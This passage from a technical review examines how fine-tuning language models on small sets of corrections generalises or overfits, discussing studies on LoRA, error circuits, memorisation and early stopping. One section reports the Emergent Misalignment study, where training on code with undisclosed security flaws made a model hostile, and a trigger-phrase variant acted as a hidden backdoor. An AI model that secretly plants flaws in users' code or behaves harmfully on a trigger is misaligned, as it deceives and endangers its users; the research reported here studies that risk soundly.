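Training on one example in this experiment is also very different from training on one correction. The model made 1,024 attempts at the problem in each round, so it learned from many varied solutions of its own, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on one correction repeats a single fixed text. Wang and colleagues found that the model reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training problem within 100 steps but kept improving on other problems for well over a thousand more. Much later, its solutions to the training problem turned into long multilingual gibberish mixed with correct calculations, while its solutions to the test problems stayed readable and accurate. These results are encouraging, but fine-tuning on a fixed correction may not work the same way.

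### A correction skill that LoRA did not teach

A result in *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict Tsui's. The researchers pretrained models from scratch on computer-generated school maths problems with only correct solutions. These models sometimes began calculating a quantity before working out the values it depends on. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on solutions containing such mistakes, each followed immediately by a marker meaning "go back" and the correct step.

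| Training | Average accuracy over all tests |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on correct solutions only | 91.8% |
| The same, then LoRA on corrections at the lowest rank | 85.2% |
| The same, then LoRA with the best settings | 92.9% |
| The same, then full fine-tuning on as much data again | 96.9% |
| Pretraining on solutions with corrections | 96.2% |

LoRA barely helped at best, and at its lowest rank it made results worse, even though the models saw about as much correction data as pretraining data. Full fine-tuning worked, but at this scale it amounts to a second round of pretraining.

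Detecting the errors was much easier. A small addition to the model predicted with 99% accuracy whether the model could calculate a given quantity yet, though it recognised only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. Letting the model try again whenever this detector found an error raised accuracy by only about two percentage points on one set of hard problems, whereas pretraining on corrections raised it from 78% to about 95%. Ye and colleagues suggest that to correct an error, the model has to revise the calculations behind it, not just notice that something is wrong. Mita and Yanaka found a similar gap between detection and correction in grammar.

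The two studies can both be right, because the tasks differ in several ways:

- Llama's pretraining text very likely included people correcting themselves and each other. The pretraining data in the maths study contained no corrections at all, so there was nothing of the kind to elicit.
- Tsui measured recovery from inserted errors, many of which the model could already correct in a user's message. Ye and colleagues measured whether models solved more problems overall, which requires them to overcome their own mistakes.
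- The Llama model started at 2% to 14% on its own errors and had a lot of room to improve. The maths models already solved about 92% of problems, so only the hardest cases remained.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models trained only on correct solutions can't acquire error correction through LoRA. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because they applied LoRA only to the embeddings and two of the matrices in each attention layer, and accuracy generally rose with the rank. Their correction data was also as large as the pretraining set, well beyond the small and medium-sized datasets on which Thinking Machines found LoRA to match full fine-tuning. Still, the result is a good reason not to expect a small LoRA addition to create a skill that pretraining didn't prepare the model to learn.

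Elicitation seems the more likely explanation for missing imports in Python, since pretraining data includes many correct import lines. But the model has never seen the module names in a company's private library. Corrections might bring out the tendency to import whatever a program uses, but the model would still have to learn each name from the corrections or get it from the prompt.

### RESCUE: repairing a recurring error in a small circuit

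If a few corrections can change behaviour on many cases, the cause of an error pattern may lie in a small part of the model. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts, which they call error circuits, in a Qwen model and a Llama model with 8 billion weights each. An error circuit is a set of rows in the weight matrices of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

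The researchers kept the weights fixed and trained a switch for each row, aiming to turn off as few rows as possible while making corrected solutions more likely and preserving solutions that were already right. They then refined the switches by reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts and turned back on any rows that didn't need to be off. They can leave the remaining rows off, or turn them back on and fine-tune only those rows on the corrections.

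For each model, Liu and colleagues built five sets of 100 school maths problems. Each set started from a single problem the model had got wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote variants with different names, numbers and settings but the same sequence of operations. In one set, the task was to find an average after dropping the lowest value. Turning off 0.26% to 0.74% of the rows corrected most of the errors in every set.

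Liu and colleagues had also used most of those problems to find the circuit, so this doesn't show that the repair generalises. They therefore had Gemini reword all the problems and tested the same circuits on the new versions, without further training. The table shows average accuracy over the five sets.

| Model | Original wording: before | Original wording: rows off | New wording: before | New wording: rows off |
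|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8% | 89.0% | 9.8% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 94.2% | 28.6% | 74.8% |

All ten circuits helped with the reworded problems, by 8 to 66 points. Most of the repair carried over in Llama, but most of it was lost in Qwen, which suggests that the Qwen circuits had fitted the original sentences more than the reasoning error behind them. When the researchers searched again using the reworded problems, they found circuits that reached 95% on both of the Qwen sets they tried, compared with 42% and 25% for the original circuits.

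Liu and colleagues conclude that the circuits capture the causes of recurring failures, not just their wording. But the reworded problems in this test kept the original numbers and answers, so a repair that had partly memorised answers could also have succeeded. The Qwen model has about a million such rows, so a choice of some 3,000 of them can easily encode 100 short answers. Changing the numbers as well as the wording would have ruled out memorised answers as an explanation.

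A control experiment shows that the location matters. Liu and colleagues started from random sets of rows, the same size as the circuits, and applied the same training. Average accuracy on the four error patterns they tried was at most 13.5%, compared with 90% to 95% for the circuits.

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on new problems, after a separate repair on a mixture of errors. They used GSM8K, a public test of school maths that they had kept out of the repair data. Qwen's accuracy rose from 80% to 91% when they fine-tuned only the rows in the circuit, and to 88% with ordinary LoRA on the same corrections. Llama's accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the circuit but fell to 50% with LoRA. All the scores are whole percentages, so each test may have used only 100 questions. If so, Llama's gain could be chance, but its 23-point drop under LoRA is too large to be.

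By contrast, repairs aimed at one error pattern changed the GSM8K score by six points at most, and usually by two or less. Some of those errors may be rare in the test, but there is no sign that correcting one kind of reasoning error did much to reduce the others.

### Information in the prompt and in the weights

The same corrections may generalise differently if developers put them in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on them. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information both ways. They used invented facts and mostly nonsense words, so the model couldn't have learned the answers beforehand.

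In one dataset, sentences named a fictional celebrity and then described them, and the model was tested on giving the name from the description. With the entire dataset in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to give names that had been answers in training, whatever the question. The gradient formula predicts this competition between tokens, since training makes the trained answers more likely at the expense of the right one. The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller with nonsense words. Fine-tuning also did better than chance on reversed facts when they belonged to a larger body of related facts, which gave the model other ways to reach the answer.

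Those are facts, whereas a correction teaches something closer to a procedure. Lampinen and colleagues also tested an invented procedure that resembles taking a derivative, with rules such as turning $b^x$ into $x^b$ and "sin" into "meep". They trained the model on some combinations of rules, such as exponentials multiplied by polynomials, and tested it on others. With only a few examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them, but fine-tuning improved steadily as the number of examples grew.

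Surprisingly, the model did about as well on new combinations as on new examples of the combinations it was trained on. It apparently learned the separate rules and could recombine them, which is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a procedure and not just a list of answers. But the experiment was exploratory, with three training sets of each size, and the score measured how closely the output matched the right answer, not whether it was correct.

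Putting information in the prompt doesn't always work better than fine-tuning. On some of the tests, a smaller Gemini model did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning. A prompt full of corrections also takes up space and computation every time the model runs.

Lampinen and colleagues combined prompting with fine-tuning. They put the training data in a prompt, had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on facts consistently worked better with these additions, and often beat using the prompt alone. Developers with 12 `json` fixes could ask a model to state the general rule and write examples for other modules, then train on those too. In the linear model, this would strengthen the shared feature relative to the one for `json`. Nobody appears to have tested this on import errors. The generated examples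 would also need to include programs that require no import.

For the invented procedure, the researchers instead added a short description before each answer, such as "This looks like a Exponential function multiplied by a Trigonometric function". This improved results more with eight training examples than with four. Putting the same description after the answer didn't help, so the benefit probably came from the model identifying the kind of problem before solving it. Descriptions written by a language model didn't help either, although the researchers hadn't tried to refine the prompt for them. The equivalent for import errors would be to train the model to list the modules a program needs before it writes the first line.

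## Overfitting to a small set of corrections

Training usually makes several passes, called epochs, through the data. With 40 corrections, an extra epoch takes almost no compute, so developers may continue until the model gets all 40 right. The extra training could be harmless, or it could damage the model in ways that testing on those 40 programs wouldn't detect.

### Four outcomes and how to measure them

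- In harmless memorisation, the model stores particular fixes but does no worse on anything else. The corrections have high memorisation scores, while success on new programs that need an import holds steady or rises.
- Overfitting is a better fit to the training examples bought with worse performance on held-out cases. As training continues, the model does better on the corrected programs and worse on new ones that need an import.
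- Over-application appears in programs that need no import. Running them isn't enough to detect it, because Python ignores an unused `import json` and the program still passes its tests. Developers have to compare the import lines with the names that the program uses.
- Loss of earlier abilities appears in tasks unrelated to the corrections, such as sorting a list or parsing a date, on which the tuned model does worse than the original.

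The following numbers are invented. They describe one model at four points in a training run on 40 import fixes.

| Epochs | Corrected programs solved | New programs that need an import, solved | Programs given an import they don't need | Unrelated tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 2% | 70% |
| 2 | 80% | 75% | 3% | 70% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 3% | 70% |
| 10 | 100% | 70% | 30% | 55% |

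After five epochs the model may have memorised all 40 fixes without losing any earlier abilities. After ten it has overfitted, applies the fix where it isn't needed, and has lost earlier abilities. Developers who looked only at the corrected programs would not see this difference.

The harms don't have to arrive together, and over-application can hide behind a good held-out score.

### Memorisation and generalisation in the same model

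In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether memorisation and generalisation can coexist. They fine-tuned models on logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from what the islanders say. They then changed the training puzzles slightly, for instance by altering one statement. Their memorisation score multiplies accuracy on the original puzzles by the share of solved puzzles that the model no longer solves after the change. A model that solves 95% of the originals and still solves 60% of those after the change scores 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38.

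The fine-tuned models solved nearly all their training puzzles but often failed on altered versions, which suggests heavy memorisation. They also got better at puzzles they had never seen, including puzzles with a different number of islanders. The score doesn't come from a removal experiment, and a model can also fail an altered puzzle because its reasoning is unreliable. The improvement on unseen puzzles is harder to explain without some general learning. It fits the linear model above, in which each correction strengthens both a shared feature and a private one.

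### Over-memorisation: stable accuracy, rising perplexity

A later experiment followed the same question over many epochs. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, measured both accuracy and perplexity on test problems. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\mathrm{ppl} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\right).$$

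A perplexity of 4 means the model gives the tokens of the reference solution a typical probability of one in four. In ordinary overfitting, test perplexity rises and test accuracy falls. Ruan and colleagues found a stage in which perplexity rose steeply but accuracy stayed the same, which they call over-memorisation.

The table shows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA. It was trained on 10,000 coding examples for HumanEval but only 300 examples for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

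| Epochs | HumanEval perplexity | HumanEval solved | GPQA perplexity | GPQA correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 37.8% | 4.80 | 5.4% |
| 2 | 1.82 | 47.0% | 4.51 | 21.6% |
| 4 | 2.13 | 48.2% | 7.47 | 22.3% |
| 6 | 2.58 | 50.6% | 14.77 | 25.0% |
| 8 | 3.26 | 48.2% | 30.08 | 23.0% |
| 10 | 4.08 | 50.6% | 40.53 | 25.0% |

The GPQA columns are weak evidence that the model retains its accuracy. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would give 25%, and the early rise may come from the model learning to answer in the right format.

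Perplexity on HumanEval was lowest before any fine-tuning, so developers who chose the version with the lowest perplexity would have kept the untuned model, which solved 13 percentage points fewer problems. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts one reference program, but many other programs would also pass the tests. A model can therefore become very sure of its own way of writing a solution, give the reference a low probability and still be right.

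High learning rates caused over-memorisation sooner, but cutting the rate tenfold only delayed it. After 20 epochs at the lower rate, perplexity on GSM8K had reached 16 and accuracy was still above 70%. Perplexity rose earlier under full fine-tuning than under LoRA.

Ruan and colleagues compared a model after three epochs of training with the same model after ten. The ten-epoch version scored slightly higher on GSM8K (76.4% against 75.6%), but slightly lower when they added a neutral opening such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together" (an average of 72.4% against 74.1% over four openings). It also averaged lower on six maths tests from other sources (58.1% against 60.2%), though it scored higher on one of the six.

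These losses are small and come from one pair of checkpoints, so they may be partly due to chance, though their direction is plausible. Whether this counts as overfitting also depends on which cases the developers hold out. There was no overfitting on GSM8K, which resembles the training data. Tests on new programs built from the same templates as the corrections could miss overfitting in the same way.

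### How many corrections, and how often

The published experiment closest to fine-tuning on a small set of corrections is in *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Its system searches for questions that a model gets wrong, either by moving to new topics or by writing variants of a question the model has already failed, and then groups the failures into patterns. Huang, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on these failures. Performance on error-prone questions improved as the training set grew to about 150 to 200 examples. Beyond that the gains shrank, and with the largest training sets performance dropped slightly. Scores on general benchmarks stayed stable, so there was no sign of lost abilities.

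As a possible explanation, Huang and colleagues suggest that larger sets concentrated too heavily on narrow groups of failures, so that redundant cases pulled the model towards local patterns. The result also does not show how far the models generalised. Because the search generates variants of failed questions, a test question could be a near-copy of a training question unless the split kept variants together.

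The figure of 150 to 200 training examples is not a general optimum either, because it covers all the failure patterns at once. The search grouped one Llama model's failures into 19 patterns, so 200 examples with a similar spread would include about ten per pattern. Erfanian and colleagues, by contrast, saw a code model get worse with 5,000 examples and better with 50,000.

Repetition matters at least as much as the number of examples. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) fine-tuned StarCoder2 models on 20,000 Java files. They gave each model 100 tokens from a training file and checked whether it reproduced a later 50-token passage exactly. After one epoch, the 15-billion-parameter model reproduced 55% of the passages in the main test.

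That sounds as if one look were enough to memorise half of a dataset, but it wasn't one look. Every passage in that test occurred more than three times in the fine-tuning data. The model could also reproduce 30% of them before fine-tuning, presumably because much Java code is standard text. The effect of repetition is clearest after three epochs:

| Copies of the passage in the fine-tuning data | Reproduced before fine-tuning | Reproduced after three epochs |
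|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 30.0% | 60.9% |

The model could rarely reproduce a passage with a single copy, which it saw three times in all. Among passages with three copies, it reproduced 69% of the licence notices but only 39% of the ordinary code. This suggests that a model trained on corrections will first memorise the shared template around the fixes.

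Salerno and colleagues checked the validation loss after each epoch, and it didn't rise. By that measure the model had memorised without overfitting, although the memorisation may still harm people whose private code is in the data. Fine-tuning also reduced the share of repeated pretraining passages that the model could reproduce, from 45.5% to 15.5%. The model had lost stored text, but this doesn't show that it had become worse at programming.

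### The memorisation barrier

Memorisation from pretraining might also prevent a model from learning from its fine-tuning examples. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this the memorisation barrier in *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck*. Their main case was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek Coder model fine-tuned on OriGen, a collection of 222,075 Verilog tasks with solutions.

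To estimate what the model had already memorised, they averaged its loss on the 20% of tokens in each example to which it gave the lowest probability. A low average means that the model predicted even these tokens well. The untuned model's averages overlapped heavily with the tuned model's on OriGen, but were much higher on a set of biographies of invented authors, which the untuned model can't have seen.

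This measure is flawed because predictable code also gets a low loss. Verilog has a rigid syntax, while the biographies are full of invented names and facts, so a gap between their losses does not prove that the model had memorised the Verilog. Wang and colleagues' comparison of the untuned model to an optimiser stuck in a poor local optimum is also doubtful. Familiar examples produce small gradients, so they should mostly waste training time without preventing the model from learning from other examples.

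Deleting the familiar examples gave inconsistent results. Removing the most memorised 10% of OriGen substantially improved DeepSeek Coder's single-attempt success rate, bringing it to its highest level. The best deletion rate was 30% for the share of problems DeepSeek Coder solved at least once in five attempts, and about 20% for CodeLlama's single-attempt success rate.

There are several likely reasons. Deletion removes an example's useful content along with its familiar text. Which examples are familiar depends on the model's pretraining. The two measures also differ, since consistent output scores better with one attempt and varied output scores better with five. Chance could also shift the best rate, because each rate requires a new fine-tuning run. A comparison with random deletion of the same size would show whether familiarity mattered.

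Wang and colleagues propose to keep all the examples and add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}} + \alpha\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid h)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \beta \log p(y \mid z)\right].$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal representation of the input at a middle layer, and $z$ is a compressed, noisy version of it. The first term in the brackets measures how far $z$ departs from a fixed, uninformative distribution $p(z)$, so it grows as $z$ carries more detail about the particular input. The second rewards $z$ for keeping the information needed to predict the answer $y$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty and the balance between its two terms. This is an information bottleneck, which removes detail from $z$ and is intended to remove memorised quirks first.

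The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the bottleneck version, as percentages of problems.

| Model and test | Solved in a single attempt: ordinary | Bottleneck | Solved at least once in ten: ordinary | Bottleneck | Solved all ten times: ordinary | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Verilog, human descriptions | 42.6 | 52.0 | 57.8 | 55.8 | 27.6 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek, Verilog, machine descriptions | 67.8 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 69.2 |
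| Llama 3 8B, HumanEval | 56.7 | 61.6 | 79.3 | 79.9 | 30.5 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek base version, HumanEval | 51.3 | 54.6 | 64.1 | 70.7 | 32.1 | 39.6 |

In the first three rows, the bottleneck mainly made the model solve the same problems more reliably and hardly changed how many it could solve at least once. That is valuable, but it isn't what one would expect if the bottleneck had removed a barrier to new knowledge. A simpler penalty, such as one on large weights, might have helped as much. The CodeLlama results for human descriptions also contain an error, since ordinary fine-tuning supposedly solved 44.0% of problems at least once in ten attempts but 48.7% at least twice.

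### LoRA rank

Developers who use LoRA can also limit what the model stores by choosing a lower rank, which leaves fewer numbers to train. Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, derives how the error on new cases depends on this choice. Suppose that the ideal change to a $d \times d$ weight matrix has rank $r^*$. A LoRA of lower rank can't represent all of that change, and more data won't help. At rank $r \ge r^*$, the extra error from having only $n$ examples grows roughly as

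$$\frac{rd}{n}.$$

The best rank is then $r^*$, and doubling it doubles the extra error. This holds for training that simply minimises the loss. A method that also penalises the size of the change, and so settles on a suitable rank by itself, avoids the cost. (Two of the theorems seem to conflict here, because one of them puts the $rd/n$ cost on every method.)

The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped around the ideal change and that $n$ is large. With 40 corrections, rank 8 and $d = 4{,}096$, the formula gives 819, far above any loss a model would have, so it can't guide the choice of rank for a set this small.

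The paper's experiments are a closer match, with 500 training examples each, but they use small text classifiers and don't involve code. Each figure is the average validation loss over seven runs.

| Rank | DistilBERT, sentiment | DistilBERT, paraphrases | RoBERTa, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.403 | 0.601 | 0.440 |
| 8 | 0.385 | 0.584 | 0.326 |
| 32 | 0.400 | 0.574 | 0.271 |
| 64 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.319 |
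| 128 | 0.519 | 0.637 | 0.642 |

Rank 128 was significantly worse than the best rank on both sentiment tasks. On each task, it did worse in all seven pairs, which gives the lowest possible p-value for a two-sided test with seven pairs (0.016). On paraphrases, the difference could be due to chance. DistilBERT's loss on sentiment hardly changed between ranks 1 and 64.

Overfitting may not be the cause even at rank 128. Arunan J used the same learning rate throughout and didn't scale the LoRA addition down as the rank grew, so each step changed the weights more at high ranks. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90% to 65% on a task where guessing gives about 50%, which looks more like unstable training. Training losses would help to tell the two apart, because an overfitted model has a low training loss. The rank with the lowest loss also isn't always the most accurate. On sentiment, DistilBERT had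 its lowest loss at rank 8 but was slightly more accurate at rank 64.

### Insecure code: a narrow dataset with broad effects

A model can also learn too much from its examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time to eight questions the researchers had selected, none of which involved code. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

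The flawed code alone doesn't explain the broad effect. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared, even though the answers were the same. The original model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would slip flaws into a user's program, and what it learned applied far beyond programming.

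Models trained on only 500 of the tasks showed much less of the effect, even when they repeated those tasks often enough to match the number of training steps. Repeating a few examples is therefore not a substitute for adding new ones. Variety helps a model learn what the examples share, which may not be the feature the developers had in mind.

Corrections are meant to remove faults, so import fixes are unlikely to have such an effect. But this result is hard to fit into a simple contrast between memorising and generalising. Testing only on new coding tasks would have shown successful generalisation without revealing the hostile answers.

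### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Some researchers attribute memorisation to supervised fine-tuning itself, meaning training on fixed correct answers. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one task, the model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gave the new rule. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further supervised training lowered it to 3.4%.

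The gain from reinforcement learning is modest, and the training started from a model that had already had some supervised training, which the researchers found necessary to make its answers follow the required format. The damage from supervised training is clearer, but all the training examples used one rule, so "count a king as 10" fitted them as well as "follow the rule in the prompt" did. Similarly, "always add an import" fits a set of corrections in which every program needs one.

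Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) replied along these lines in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They varied the instructions during supervised training on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The models then handled unfamiliar instructions. Adding worked reasoning to the answers helped with harder problems, such as games with five cards. With both changes, supervised training matched or beat the reinforcement-learning baselines.

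The reply undermines the claim that supervised training can only memorise, but it doesn't show that supervised training and reinforcement learning are equivalent. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from many different attempts of its own, while developers who use fixed answers have to supply that variety themselves. For corrections, the choice of examples probably matters more than the choice between these methods. The PyLang result also suggests this, since reinforcement learning left the gap between PyLang and Python almost unchanged.

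### Remedies

The evidence is strongest for using varied examples. The insecure-code experiment held the number of training steps fixed and changed only how many distinct examples the model saw, while the card-game reply changed only the instructions and the form of the answers. In both, models generalised more broadly when the training data was more varied. However, neither used corrections of a recurring error, and the insecure-code results show that broader generalisation isn't always desirable.

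Adding examples that need no correction to the training set directly addresses over-application. Betley and colleagues provide indirect evidence that this works. In one version of their experiment, they trained a model on answers that were insecure when the prompt contained a certain trigger phrase and secure otherwise. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions only when the trigger was present, so it had learned from the two kinds of example when to behave this way.

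*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical example, a system built by their company, Fastino Labs, that finds a deployed model's failures, writes training data to correct them and retrains the model. While improving a spam filter, the system added examples of spam that the filter had missed. Each addition made the filter flag more legitimate messages, until the system also added legitimate messages that resembled spam. In all, adding 55 examples to the existing 4,458 raised the $F_1$ score from 0.983 to 0.997.

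The system usually reserves 25% to 35% of its training data for such near-misses. For import fixes, these could be programs that mention JSON in a comment but never use the module, or that already import it.

Replay mixes some old training data with the new corrections. When Atreja and colleagues improve an already fine-tuned model, they take 10% to 20% of the new dataset from the old one. They always restart from the original pretrained model, so their replay protects what the model learned in earlier fine-tuning, not its abilities from pretraining. Replaying general maths problems might prevent losses like Llama's 23-point fall on GSM8K after LoRA in the *RESCUE* experiments, but those experiments did not test this.

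The *Pioneer Agent* results can't show how much replay or near-misses contribute separately, because the system combines them with filtering, repeated attempts and a rule that rejects any model with more than two new failures on a set of previously correct cases. Its clearest controlled test used GSM8K training examples that all had correct answers, though some had corrupted questions. Accuracy on 572 test questions was 72.2% after training on the system's data, 64.4% after training on everything, and 71.2% after training on everything except the examples with corrupted questions. The system's data beat leaving out the corrupted examples by only about six test questions, so most of its benefit over training on everything could have come from removing bad examples.

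The paper's abstract also says that naive retraining "degrades by up to 43 points", but that figure is the final gap between the two systems on one task. The naively retrained model's own score on that task fell only from 34.0% to 33.1%.

How well early stopping limits memorisation depends on which measure developers use to decide when to stop. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models on up to 5,000 examples and found that much of the memorisation happened before validation perplexity or task performance reached its best. They then stopped training once the models' outputs shared too many short word sequences with the training text. This cut memorisation by more than half, from 12–26% of examples to 5–12%, depending on the model. It also left task scores about 7 to 9 points below their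 best, which is a large loss to accept unless the training data is private. A penalty on overconfident word sequences reduced memorisation further and lowered task scores by about 4 to 5 points. Slack and Al Moubayed leave testing the penalty on code generation and mathematical reasoning to future work.

For corrections, success on held-out programs, including some that need no import, is the better signal of when to stop training. The best stopping point varies by task. Summaries of news articles were best after one epoch in the experiments by Atreja and colleagues, and a small Llama model did best on school maths after two, whereas HumanEval scores in the over-memorisation study did not deteriorate through ten. Keeping earlier checkpoints makes it easy to return to a better version, as the *Pioneer Agent* system did when a second round of training lowered a classifier's accuracy from 99.3%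 to 98.5%. However, stopping early can't supply examples missing from the training data, such as programs that need no import.
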